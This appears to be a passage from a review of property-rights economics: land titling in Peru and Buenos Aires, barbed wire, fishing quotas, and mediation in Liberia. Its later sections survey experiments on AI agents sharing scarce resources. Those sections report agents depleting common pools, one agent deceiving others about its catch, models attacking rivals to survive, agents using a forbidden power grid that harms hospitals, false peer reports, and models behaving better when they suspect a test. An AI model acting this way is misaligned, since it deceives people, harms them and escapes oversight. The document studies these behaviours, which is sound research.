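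The experimenters should also run every version at a low θ, such as 0.25, where private defence is most likely to work. If ten owners who moved first kept predators away as well as a faithful agent did, Hobbesians would have to explain why an enforcer is necessary. If the owners instead guarded less and less, each waiting for the others to do it, advocates of private defence could no longer rely on results from experiments with pairs.

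## Do secure property rights free effort for production in practice?

The models predict that people whose claims become safer will spend less effort on guarding and taking and more on producing. Sceptics doubt that legal rights have this effect, because a title may add nothing to the protection that neighbours already give one another, and people who expect a government to hand out titles may fight over who gets them. Economists have tested both views by studying land titles, fences, fishing quotas and the settlement of land disputes.

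### Titles for squatters in Peru

In 1997 about a quarter of Peru's urban population lived in squatter settlements on the edges of cities, many of them on unused state land. By one count, getting a deed took 207 steps in 48 government offices and an average of 43 months. A pilot project in Lima and then a national programme replaced this process with a free one in which officials went from neighbourhood to neighbourhood and titled nearly everyone who qualified. By December 2001, the national programme had registered nearly 1.2 million owners.

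*Property Rights, Community Public Goods, and Household Time Allocation* (Field, 2004) used a survey of 2,750 households from March 2000, when the programme had reached only some neighbourhoods. In both kinds of neighbourhood, some households already held titles and had little to gain from a new one. Field measured the gap in work between squatters and these title-holders where the programme had arrived, and subtracted the same gap where it had not. If the neighbourhoods the programme had reached simply had more jobs for everyone, both groups there would work more and the increase would cancel out.

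Survey respondents also reported how they protected their homes, and one of the listed measures was keeping a person there. For a squatter household with four working-age members and fifteen years in the house, two years of the programme cut the probability of naming this measure by 37 percentage points, or 45%. (Field's introduction gives a reduction of 36%.) Households with more than four people showed no detectable change, because someone was usually at home anyway. The answers do not show how long the person stayed in, or whether they had other reasons to be there.

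Squatters' use of time changed in other ways too.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the programme |
|---|---|
| Households running a business from home | down 47% |
| Weekly hours of work, average household | up 12.3, not statistically significant |
| Weekly hours of work, household with three working-age members and ten years' residence | up 23.2 |
| Share of such households' children who work | down 2.6 percentage points, against an average of 7.8% |

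Working hours rose most in small households that had arrived recently. Field had predicted this, since a small family is more likely to have to keep a worker at home, and a new one can rely less on its neighbours. A trend that simply favoured richer or poorer families would not produce this pattern, because household size and length of residence are related to poverty in opposite directions. Newly titled squatters also spent almost twice as much time in organised activities away from home, such as sport and religious groups, which more jobs alone would not explain.

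Some of the guarding had been collective. Neighbourhoods that the programme had reached were much less likely than others to have groups that allocated land and watched over it, although both had reported about as many such groups before titling. More households in the programme neighbourhoods had used the courts, but their use of the police did not differ. A title acts like ρ in the models by providing protection that the owner does not have to supply, so private guarding falls. Field's figures exclude what this protection costs the state. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out more generally that enforcement is expensive for the state and for citizens even where property is fairly secure.

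The published article on hours of work, Field (2007), in *Entitled to work*, again found a substantial increase.

### Were people really staying at home to guard?

In *The work of economics*, Mitchell (2005) found an earlier version of Field's results implausible. He saw no good evidence that squatters had to guard their homes. People from one village typically planned a settlement together, gave each family a plot in advance and rebuilt their communal associations in the city. Such neighbours could protect one another's houses.

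That description fits many settlements, but it does not explain why far fewer households surveyed in Field's 2004 article reported keeping someone at home after the programme arrived. The description also fits the decline in neighbourhood land groups. If squatters were guarding together, a title could save them that effort as well.

Mitchell also asked where the new jobs had come from, since Peru's economy was doing badly in the late 1990s. Field had no data on this. Squatters who no longer had to guard their homes may have taken work that others would otherwise have done. If so, the country gained less than the households did.

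His most serious objection concerns the order in which neighbourhoods got their titles. The pilot project worked in central Lima, mostly in the least poor of the informal districts, where outside jobs were easier to reach. Huancayo, at the other extreme, was a highland city full of refugees from the war between the government and Maoist rebels. It supplied about a third of the households still waiting for the programme and none of those already reached. Many of its families lived on aid, work at home and occasional trips to farm their old land.

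Huancayo can hardly account for the average effect in the 2004 article, because Field's calculations allow the gap between squatters and older title-holders to differ from city to city. A city with no titled neighbourhoods therefore provides no information about how titling changes that gap. The order of titling within Lima is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Squatters in the centre may have had better access to jobs than squatters on the outskirts, for reasons that mattered less to people with older titles.

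A land dispute in Buenos Aires gave a cleaner comparison. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland that they believed belonged to the state. It belonged to private owners, and in 1984 the province passed a law to buy them out and give the land to the squatters. The owners of eight of the thirteen tracts accepted the compensation, and the squatters there received titles in 1989. The other owners went to court for more money, and most of those cases were still running two decades later. The plots were neighbouring and nearly identical, so whether a family had title depended on the decision of a former owner it had never dealt with.

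Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, compared these families in 2003 and 2007. Land titles improved an index of housing quality by 37% and increased the built area by 12%. Titled households averaged 5.1 members and untitled ones 6.1. But the heads of titled households did no better in the labour market, and an earlier version of the study, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005), also reports no effect on labour income. Whitney and colleagues (2018) reproduced Galiani and Schargrodsky's findings and judged them robust.

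This is evidence against expecting titles to raise hours of work everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the guarding explanation for Peru, because the Argentine families had large households and had lived on their plots for about twenty years, and Field found the smallest effects among families like these. Galiani and Schargrodsky also tested whether untitled families kept extra relatives in the house as guards. They expected such relatives to be men more often, but found that they were men less often. But women can guard a house too. Field quotes a street seller in Lima who left her mother at home because she feared people would seize the house.

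The Buenos Aires result is relevant to p, the fraction of a claim that its owner expects to keep. A family that expects to keep its house has more reason to build solid walls. The title also made the house easier to sell and more useful as savings, so security may not explain the whole improvement. Greater wealth probably explains little of it, because titled families bought no more refrigerators or televisions than untitled ones.

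Land titles can even lead owners to work more on their own property. *The impact of land titling on labor allocation* (2010) examines a rural land titling programme in Peru and separates two effects. Owners who need to guard their land less can work elsewhere, but owners who feel secure also invest in their land, which makes work there more productive. The second effect was much larger. Hours worked away from home are therefore a poor general measure of how much effort a title frees.

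### Barbed wire

On the American Plains, many farmers had legal title to their land but could not keep other people's cattle off it. Most of the laws there required farmers to fence cattle out. Without a lawful fence, a farmer usually had no right to compensation for trampled crops. Wood for fences was scarce and too expensive to haul in.

Hornbeck (2010), in *Barbed Wire*, treats the arrival of the new fencing as a sharp fall in the cost of protecting land. In Iowa, a rod (about 5 metres) of wooden fence cost $0.91 to $1.31 to build in 1871. A rod of barbed wire fence cost $0.60 in 1874 and less than $0.30 in 1885. Much of the fall in price came from cheaper steel, which was unrelated to the prospects of farming on the Plains.

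Each dollar spent on guarding bought at least three times as much fence as before. If effort is measured in dollars, this is a fall in the models' θ, the effectiveness of taking relative to guarding. A threefold fall in θ can turn partial protection into full deterrence for an owner who moves first.

Counties with almost no woodland had the most to gain from barbed wire, so Hornbeck compared them with counties that already had enough wood for fences. Between 1880 and 1900, the share of farmland improved for cultivation or pasture rose by 19 percentage points more in the counties with the least woodland. Their crop productivity also rose by 23% more between 1880 and 1890. All of that gain came from crops that cattle could easily damage, and none from hay. Land in the counties studied gained value equal to about 0.9% of the country's annual output.

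Cheap fences also help farmers control their own cattle, which could have raised output without any change in security. Hornbeck doubts that this explains the main results. If it did, farmers should have kept more cattle alongside their crops. Instead, the counties most affected specialised in one or the other, and cattle production grew little.

Legal reform had achieved much less. From 1872, counties in Kansas could make cattle owners liable for damage to unfenced crops, and other states tried similar laws. These laws appear to have had little effect, since a farmer on the frontier still had to prove whose cattle had done the damage and then collect compensation. This supports Grossman's claim that a legal right is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effective one.

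Barbed wire initially brought conflict. Hornbeck cites earlier research which found that farmers and cattle-raisers had mostly avoided violence because farmers gave way and settled elsewhere, which left good land unfarmed. Once wire let farmers hold that land, ranchers had more reason to resist. Ranchers also used wire themselves, sometimes illegally, to enclose land they wanted to control. TED describes masked gangs with names like the Blue Devils, who cut fences and left death threats for owners who might rebuild them. A few people died before the authorities clamped down, and the conflict was over by the late 1880s. So although wire protected land well enough to transform farming, farmers still needed some help from the authorities while people adjusted to it. Native Americans, who had used the same land before either group, fared far worse than the cowboys.

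### Ending the race to fish

Fish in the open sea cannot be fenced off. Governments often limit the total catch and close the season when boats reach the limit. The fish are a common pool and each boat's share depends on its speed, so crews race to catch as much as they can before the season closes. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to a few days a year.

Catch shares give each holder a fixed fraction of the total permitted catch. A crew with a 2% share can take it in any month, and a faster boat does not increase the share. In the contest model, this rule brings decisiveness, m, close to zero. When Alaska introduced individual quotas for halibut in 1995, the season grew to about eight months.

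Halibut could be a favourable case, so Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, studied 39 American fisheries. They matched each fishery that adopted catch shares with a similar one that did not, and compared the two before and after the change. Catch shares lengthened fishing seasons on average, whether they pooled all the fisheries or combined separate estimates for each pair. Matching helps rule out causes that affected both fisheries, such as a change in fuel prices, but it cannot rule out other reforms introduced with the quotas.

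A longer season is good evidence that crews raced less, but it does not measure how much they saved on boats and fuel. Some effort may also have shifted to competing for the quotas themselves. If officials base quotas on past catches, crews have a reason to fish harder before the quotas begin, much as the settlers in Haddock's example moved west too soon.

### Land that people can win in the Brazilian Amazon

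The studies of titles, fences and quotas measure work, investment and racing, while research on the Brazilian Amazon examines violence directly. Settlers there can gain rights to some land by occupying and using it, which makes that land worth fighting for.

In *Take What You Can*, Fetzer and Marden (2017) compared places and years that differed in how much land people could claim title to. The government had put large areas under protection, for example as nature reserves, so people could no longer hope to gain title to them. Fetzer and Marden estimate that securing the rights to land eliminated essentially all local land-related conflict, even without any change in enforcement.

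Their study is most relevant to σ, the share of income that nobody can contest. In the settlement model, arming falls to zero as σ approaches 1. But much of the land became secure because no private claimant could win it, so the study does not show that giving the same land to farmers would have been as peaceful. The government was also acting against deforestation in these years, which might by itself have discouraged land-grabbers. Some of them may also have moved to places where land was still open, in which case the local fall in conflict would overstate the fall across the region.

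Brazil's land reform diverted effort from production to conflict over land, according to *A Model of Rural Conflict* (Alston, Libecap and Mueller 1999). Civil law protected a landowner's title, but the constitution allowed the government to expropriate land that its owner was not using productively and give it to landless families. Squatters who invaded an idle estate could hope that the land reform agency would settle them there. Violence drew the agency's attention and made expropriation more likely. Owners used violence to evict squatters before the agency could expropriate the land.

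Both sides were competing for the enforcer's decision, as in the persuasion contests, but with force instead of lawyers. Land reform raised the value of winning. Using data on Brazilian states from 1988 to 1995, Alston and colleagues found that the policy may have encouraged more violence by both sides. Causation could also run the other way, since a government may send its land reform agency to the states that are already most violent. But their account of the incentives does not depend on the statistics, and it explains why a policy meant to give poor people secure land could make all land less secure while they waited.

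### Teaching people to settle

In Liberia, where property disputes are common and courts are weak, Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014) evaluated a programme that trained residents to negotiate and mediate disputes but did not offer land titles. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* covers 246 towns, 86 of which were randomly chosen to receive the training. About 15% of adults in those towns were trained. A year later, residents had resolved more of their land disputes, and fewer disputes had turned violent. People who had not attended the training also benefited.

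The towns that took part were chosen at random, so differences in wealth or earlier violence are unlikely to explain the result. But the measures relied on residents' own reports, and people who have just been taught peaceful bargaining may be less willing to admit to a fight. The programme also led to more punishment outside the law.

*Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2021) found that violent disputes were still much less common in the trained towns after three years, which makes it less likely that people were only repeating a recent lesson. But residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, while those with few connections felt less secure.

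Those feelings are evidence about β, which measures how closely a peaceful division follows relative strength. If training had simply lowered β, weaker residents should have felt safer. Training may instead have led people to expect each other to settle, which peace in the model also requires, even if mediation still left the powerful with more of the land.

### When rights calm a conflict and when they start one

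Titles reduced conflict most where they confirmed what people already held and nobody else could object. In Peru the programme covered public land and required proof of residence. It excluded plots with disputed ownership, and disputes within families or between neighbours were the most common reason for delay. Field's results therefore show the effect of securing claims that were already fairly settled, and provide little evidence about what would happen if the state gave a plot to one of two families who both believed it was theirs.

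In Buenos Aires, the province limited the former owners' rival claim to money. They could contest the price in court but could not get the land back, so they had no reason to send anyone to evict the squatters, and the squatters had no reason to attack them. Brazil's land reform, by contrast, left two parties with a legal basis for claiming the same estate and made the outcome depend partly on what they did to each other. On the Plains, fences strengthened one group's control of land that another group was used to crossing, and nobody compensated the second group.

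Rights can also lose their effect after the government issues them. Molina (2014), in *Loss of plot formality through unregistered transactions*, studies Peruvian plots that became informal again because people transferred them without telling the registry. The register then lists someone who no longer controls the plot, so two people can again plausibly claim it in a later dispute.

Galiani and Schargrodsky note that giving titles to one group of squatters might encourage others to invade land elsewhere. Their comparison of neighbouring plots could not detect this effect. Peru's titling programme limited the risk by accepting only people who had lived on their plots since before 1995. A cutoff date discourages new invasions only if people believe the government will not move it.

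## Do AI agents respect claims when nothing enforces them?

Squatters in Lima and farmers on the Plains had ideas about ownership long before they had land titles or barbed wire. The language models behind AI agents have learned from human writing, which is full of such ideas. If models act on them, norms might prevent most taking among AI agents, and platforms would need little enforcement. But people also write about theft, war and survival, and *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) argues that models trained on human writing absorb habits of reasoning that favour survival. If those habits prevail when resources run short, platforms will need enforcers, or allocation rules that leave less to gain from taking.

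Judging who owns something, respecting others' holdings and showing restraint with a common pool are three different abilities. Suppose one agent has reserved 60 of the company's 100 credits for its jobs, and nobody has claimed the other 40. A second agent may correctly judge that the 60 belong to the first and still cancel the jobs that hold them. It may also leave those jobs alone but take all 40 unclaimed credits, since a sense of ownership gives no guidance about things that nobody owns. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities in separate experiments, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

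### Judging who owns what

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 short stories about disputed property to 108 people in China and to 24 model configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each respondent divided 100 points among the rival claimants. The stories covered five kinds of dispute: how people first acquire things, whether a sale or gift transfers them, whether long possession or care creates a claim, who owns something made from another person's materials, and how a group should divide its property when it breaks up.

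Two people's answers overlapped by 70% on average, and so did a person's and a model's. Two models' answers overlapped by 83%. The last figure may matter most for preventing conflict among AI agents, because agents that agree on who owns something have less to fight about.

Models divided ownership more evenly than people did. In one story, someone digs up a piece of amber on a beach, but a wave carries it away before they can pick it up, and a second person finds and takes it. The most representative human answer gave all 100 points to the second finder. One group of models gave the second finder 40 points, and the other gave 70. Such compromises leave the loser of a dispute with a partial claim, and so with some reason to keep pressing it, even if the division looks fair.

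Models and people also responded differently to some facts. When the material was gold instead of grass, people cut the craftsman's share of the finished object by 43 points, and models cut it by only 21. In stories where others had come to regard a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder 16 more points, while people gave about 4 fewer. If agents act on such judgments, an agent could strengthen a weak claim by getting others to acknowledge it. But the stories also differed in other details, so public recognition may not fully explain the result.

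Nearly all the stories are about everyday objects, and intuitions about computing credits may differ. Xiao and colleagues add that nobody has tested whether models' answers to such questions guide how the models treat other people's property.

### Restraint with a common pool

The best-known test of restraint is GovSim, a benchmark from 2024 in which language-model agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, and decide each month how much to take. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they could not reason about the long-term effects of taking too much.

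Agents can now do much better on GovSim with the help of a coordination method. *Theory of Scene* (2026) ran the fishery for 120 rounds, ten times the usual length. Agents using the paper's method kept the fish stock at capacity until the last rounds, when saving fish no longer had any value. Agents using two rival methods lost their stock earlier. The paper also describes a collapse in which agents had been harvesting the half of the stock that would grow back, then harvested nearly all of the stock in a single round. They still divided that catch equally, so fair shares do not protect a pool if the agents misjudge how much there is to share.

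*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied how scarce the resource was. Four copies of one model managed the electricity supply of four households for 24 rounds. Each household had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so it was 2.75 kWh short even if it stored the whole surplus. Agents could draw the difference from a shared reserve, switch off some appliances, or buy electricity from the grid as a last resort. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and regrew like a fish stock, fastest when half full.

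Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. Agents could not talk to one another or see what others had taken, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The four households together lacked 11 kWh per round. The researchers varied how fast the reserve could regrow, so that this shortfall ranged from 80% to 120% of the maximum regrowth. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below half full, the level at which it regrew fastest.

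| Model | Demand at 80% of fastest regrowth | 100% | 110% | 120% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24% | 46% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could regrow as fast as they needed. When they needed 120% of what could regrow, they used up almost all of it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy from the grid, and more than 90% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

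A small cut in use would have prevented this. At the 120% level, the reserve could initially regrow by about 9.2 kWh per round, 1.8 kWh less than the households together needed. Each household could have covered its share of the shortfall by using about half a kilowatt-hour less, or 5% of its night-time demand. Small excesses add up because a depleted reserve regrows more slowly. Under the study's growth rule, drawing 11 kWh every round would empty the reserve in ten rounds. The agents took 14 to 20 rounds on average, so they did draw somewhat less than that.

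Self-interest alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested agents would do if each had to pick a fixed rule for contributing, cutting back and drawing. Agents that valued each round at 95% of the one before would have preserved the reserve under all four conditions, with no enforcer. Agents that valued it at 90% would have drained the reserve in the two scarce conditions by about as much as Grok did.

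The language models behaved as if they were impatient, but the experiment does not distinguish impatience from poor planning or a failure to coordinate. When the researchers set the models to reason more at the 120% level, Gemini's average shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, while the other two models showed no significant change. Most of the models were also small and cheap, so a stronger model might plan better.

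### Larger groups and one bad neighbour

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Having a model choose every move for so many agents would take too many calls, so they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then write them as programs. In half the prompts they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half for a selfish one.

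In their common-pool game, an agent harvesting from a full stock gets 2 units per round if it shows restraint and 4 if it takes intensively. The stock grows back completely if all agents show restraint, but it is permanently depleted if they all take intensively in the same round.

An agent that takes intensively once, while the others always show restraint, gains 2 units immediately but loses some later because the stock needs time to recover. By the game's equations, the later loss is about 0.7 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, where the agent's neighbours bear nearly all the damage. The agent gains overall in both cases, but in the large group it has almost no selfish reason to hold back.

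Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction had earned other users more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four achieved 91% of the best possible result in the common-pool game, while groups of 64 achieved 15%. Selfish instructions dominated in the larger groups. The researchers suggest that restraint survived in small groups because some of them happened to contain only restrained agents and did very well. If half of all users choose restraint, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only restrained agents, but a group of 64 almost never will.

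These figures assume that users copy success and care about nothing else, so they are more a warning about incentives than a forecast. Good instructions did help when everyone in a group had them. When all the strategies were meant to serve the group, those by Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Gemini's did well in groups of four but reached only about half the best result in groups of 64.

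A single agent can also ruin a resource that the others look after. In *Social Priors* (2026), four agents that could sustain a fishery on their own shared it with a fifth that researchers had trained to be antisocial, and no group kept the fishery going for 12 months. In one run, the fifth agent, Luke, caught 30 tons in the first month while each of the others caught 10. When they objected, Luke promised to keep to 10 tons next time, but it was privately planning each month's excuse before it went fishing. Ostrom's farmers also complained when someone wasted water, but here the complaints had no consequences.

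### Stealing and attacking under scarcity

Before language models were common, researchers studied theft among agents that learned by trial and error, such as those that drove rivals out of their apple patches. Garbus and Pollack (2023), in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put four such agents in a world where they could not fight or rob each other. The agents gathered two kinds of food by day and, in most trials, learned to swap them around a campfire at night. In one of the five main trials, an agent learned to leave some food on the ground for a rival before trading with someone else. When the researchers stopped it from leaving the food, the rival got in the way of the trade. The agent was in effect tolerating some theft to protect its trade, much as the richer dynasty in Grossman and Kim's model tolerated raids.

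Masumori and Ikegami let language-model agents take from each other directly in a world resembling Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents roam a grid looking for food. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Even standing still used one unit per step, and agents without energy died. An agent could give energy to the other, or kill it and take what it had. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal, not even survival.

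| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy (original prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The percentages imply six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of them. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in only one. Masumori and Ikegami think this change suggests that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct, but it is equally consistent with a model doing whatever seems to suit the scene. The difference may also be due to chance, which alone would produce one this large about 8% of the time.

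The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. In a world without food, killing the other agent could delay the attacker's death by at most 20 steps. The test shows what some models do when death is near and certain, which is an unusual situation for software.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) placed 16 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a world with limited food and counted between 19 and 85 attacks per run. Attacks were fewest where agents needed the most food, mainly because those agents soon starved. Attacks made up about an eighth of all actions in the mildest setting and a tenth in the harshest, so scarcity did not make agents more aggressive, though nearly every setting had only one run. An attack injured its target and cost the attacker a token, and the rules do not mention any loot,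 so these were fights more than thefts.

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns on a dwindling supply of power. They could draw on a shared battery or tap an electricity grid. The prompt warned them that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden and would harm people. Agents that used it anyway faced no penalty.

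Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Gemini model almost never used the grid. Other models used it up to 36 times in a run, even when every agent had enough power to survive. Scarcity made nearly half of the 11 models break the rule substantially more often, although in the scarcest setting all four agents could have survived by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery. The prompt told these models whose electricity it was, so better judgment about ownership would not have stopped them.

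AI agents under pressure to survive do not always attack one another. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), small open models used up energy with every token they generated and were shut down when they ran out. In one version, agents could sabotage one another using little energy, but they rarely did, even when the prompt told each to maximise its own energy. They did sometimes give others advice that subtly served themselves.

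### From simulations to deployed agents

Most deployed agents do not have to compete to survive. An office agent that runs out of credits at noon waits until midnight. A prompt that tells agents to survive, or an environment where they can starve, may therefore produce more taking than ordinary work would. But some agents also took without such pressure in the overnight token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, where they were only running routine jobs.

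The choices in these simulations are artificial too. When a short list of permitted actions includes "attack", a model may reasonably infer that attacking is part of the exercise. A deployed agent usually has to find its own way to take something, often against written rules. Overuse of a common pool is more likely to carry over to deployment, because requesting too much looks like ordinary work to both the agent and its user. Willis and colleagues cite a real case in which programs gathering training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down.

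Agents may also behave better when they suspect a test. Developers check whether their models use credentials or files that nobody gave them, but newer models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested, so good behavior in these tests could partly disappear in real use. Small changes to a prompt can also matter. Mohammadi and Yavari cut forbidden use of the grid by up to 54% by tracking each agent's "guilt" and describing it in the agent's prompt.

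No existing experiment closely resembles a large population of independent agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that a real society of agents would need many members that interact over time, have their own objectives, share rules and can act independently. They find that existing systems have only some of these features. The energy experiment gave each agent its own objective but had only four agents. Willis and colleagues studied large groups, but the agents' strategies were fixed programs, and the agents could not communicate or revise them.

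The most consistent finding is that models differ, although not always in the same way. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tested how readily agents contributed tokens to a group when they had no manager and could not communicate. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents never. This shows how much models can differ under identical rules, but it is not evidence about theft, because an agent that keeps its own tokens takes nothing from anyone. Models from the same company can also differ. GPT-4o attacked in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials and GPT-4.1 in none.

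A company that runs all its own agents can choose a restrained model and test it on the company's own work. An open platform has to deal with whatever agents arrive, and a restrained majority may not protect it. If one agent in ten behaved like Luke, about 41% of randomly formed groups of five would include at least one such agent. The other members could complain, but their restraint would only leave more for that agent to take unless they or the platform could exclude it or make its taking unprofitable.

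## Do monitoring and sanctions reduce taking among AI agents?

A platform can try to make taking unprofitable by watching its agents and penalising those that take. How well this works depends on how often the platform catches takers and how often it penalises agents that took nothing.

### Why accuracy matters as much as severity

As an illustration, suppose that the two agents in the basic contest compete for V = 100 credits on a platform that issues fines. A unit of effort spent on taking could instead have produced one credit's worth of honest work. The platform fines each unit of taking F with probability π, and by mistake fines each unit of honest work F with probability ε. An agent that moves a unit of effort from honest work to taking gives up 1 − εF and expects to pay πF. The switch therefore costs it 1 + (π − ε)F instead of 1, and each agent's taking changes from V/4 to

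V/(4(1 + (π − ε)F)).

If the platform fines taking half the time (π = 0.5), sets the fine at F = 2 and never fines honest work (ε = 0), each agent spends 12.5 on taking, down from 25. If it fines honest work just as often as taking (ε = 0.5), spending on taking returns to 25, because an agent can no longer reduce its fines by working honestly.

| Chance of fining honest work (ε), with π = 0.5 | Taking per agent, fine of 1 | Taking per agent, fine of 2 | What a unit of honest work earns, fine of 2 |
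|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 16.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the bottom row, doubling the fine does not reduce taking. It only increases the fines on honest agents, which then lose everything they make.

The kind of penalty also matters. With F = 2 and no mistakes, each agent spends 12.5 credits on taking and pays 12.5 in fines, so it nets the same 25 credits as in the basic contest. The gain from enforcement is the fines, which the platform can return or use. If the penalty destroys value instead, as a suspension does when it leaves a user's work undone, the agents lose as much in total as they did without enforcement. In this contest, that holds for a penalty of any size, because penalties reduce taking but never stop it.

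### Agents that report one another

A platform with thousands of agents may not be able to inspect everything they do, so it may ask them to report each other, much as farmers around Valencia watched their neighbours' sluices. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tests peer reporting in three simulations of 15 rounds each. In two, up to 64 agents competed for users' votes, either by marketing products on social media or by answering requests as rival chatbots. In the third, up to 20 agents shared a fishery.

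The fishery provides the most direct evidence on taking because it is a common pool. Violations in the social media simulation included invented product claims and fake endorsements. An agent that lies for votes gains at its rivals' expense but does not take anything they already have.

Half the agents in each simulation were inclined to break the rules. The researchers produced some of them by training a Qwen model on bad medical advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They produced others by telling the model to win at all costs, sometimes with a hint or an outright instruction to misuse the reporting system. Penalized agents were removed and earned nothing for the rest of the run.

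The simplest system removed any agent that another agent reported, and rule-breakers used it to remove competitors. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on bad advice filed many false reports, although nobody had told or trained them to. The system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers, so ε was nearly as high as π in the formula.

In the fishery, the same agents mostly reported accurately. The researchers suggest that the agents were acting in their own interest in both cases, because a rival marketer is worth removing whether or not it follows the rules, while an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else. Their accuracy is a hopeful sign for common pools, but agents told to win at all costs reported others so indiscriminately that most of the agents in the fishery were gone within three rounds.

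The researchers then tried four improvements. In the first, a small language model checked each report before the platform acted on it. The second also removed any agent whose report failed the check. The third gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports, and the platform gave less weight to agents with a poor reputation. In the fourth, an agent lost more reputation for a false report than it gained for an accurate one, and the loss grew with each further false report.

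The table shows the fishery results. A score of 1 means the system was no better than random removal at telling rule-breakers from rule-abiding agents, and higher scores are better.

| System | Rule-breakers trained on bad advice | Told to win at all costs | Given a hint to misuse reports | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
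| Also remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with growing penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

No system was best in every setting. Removing false reporters worked well where misuse was heaviest, but in one chatbot setting it scored 0.72, worse than random, because it treated an honest mistake as harshly as a malicious report. A reputation system with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It never removes an agent for a false report, but gives that agent's reports less weight.

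These scores measure how accurately each system removed agents, that is, how well it kept π high and ε low. They don't measure whether the remaining agents took less because they feared removal. Removing an agent that overfishes protects the fish even if it deters no other agents. The checker was a very small model, and the researchers did not test what would happen if agents tried to fool it directly.

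### A market where agents can cheat

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a more direct form of taking, in which an agent can accept a trading partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Eighteen agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods. A unit took 1 point to make and was worth 3 points to an agent that made a different good, so the agents had to trade to benefit. Ng and Shen instructed the agents to maximise their own points and told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

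The market ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, Ng and Shen added 4 programs that always cheated. They added 4 more after round 100 and another 8 after round 150, which brought the cheats to 16 of the 34 traders. They ran the market once with messages alone and once with each of seven additions. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Addition to the market | Rounds 1–50, no planted cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
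|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Monitoring, fines and suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None (messages only) | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

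The third row is the closest to a common enforcer. An automatic regulator checked each agent's last five rounds and acted against agents that had, for example, cheated in more than 40% of their trades or cheated the same partner three times. Offenders first got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. Until the cheats arrived, honest agents earned the same as in the market without a regulator. In the last 50 rounds, they earned 13% more. They also shared the gains more equally than under the mediator.

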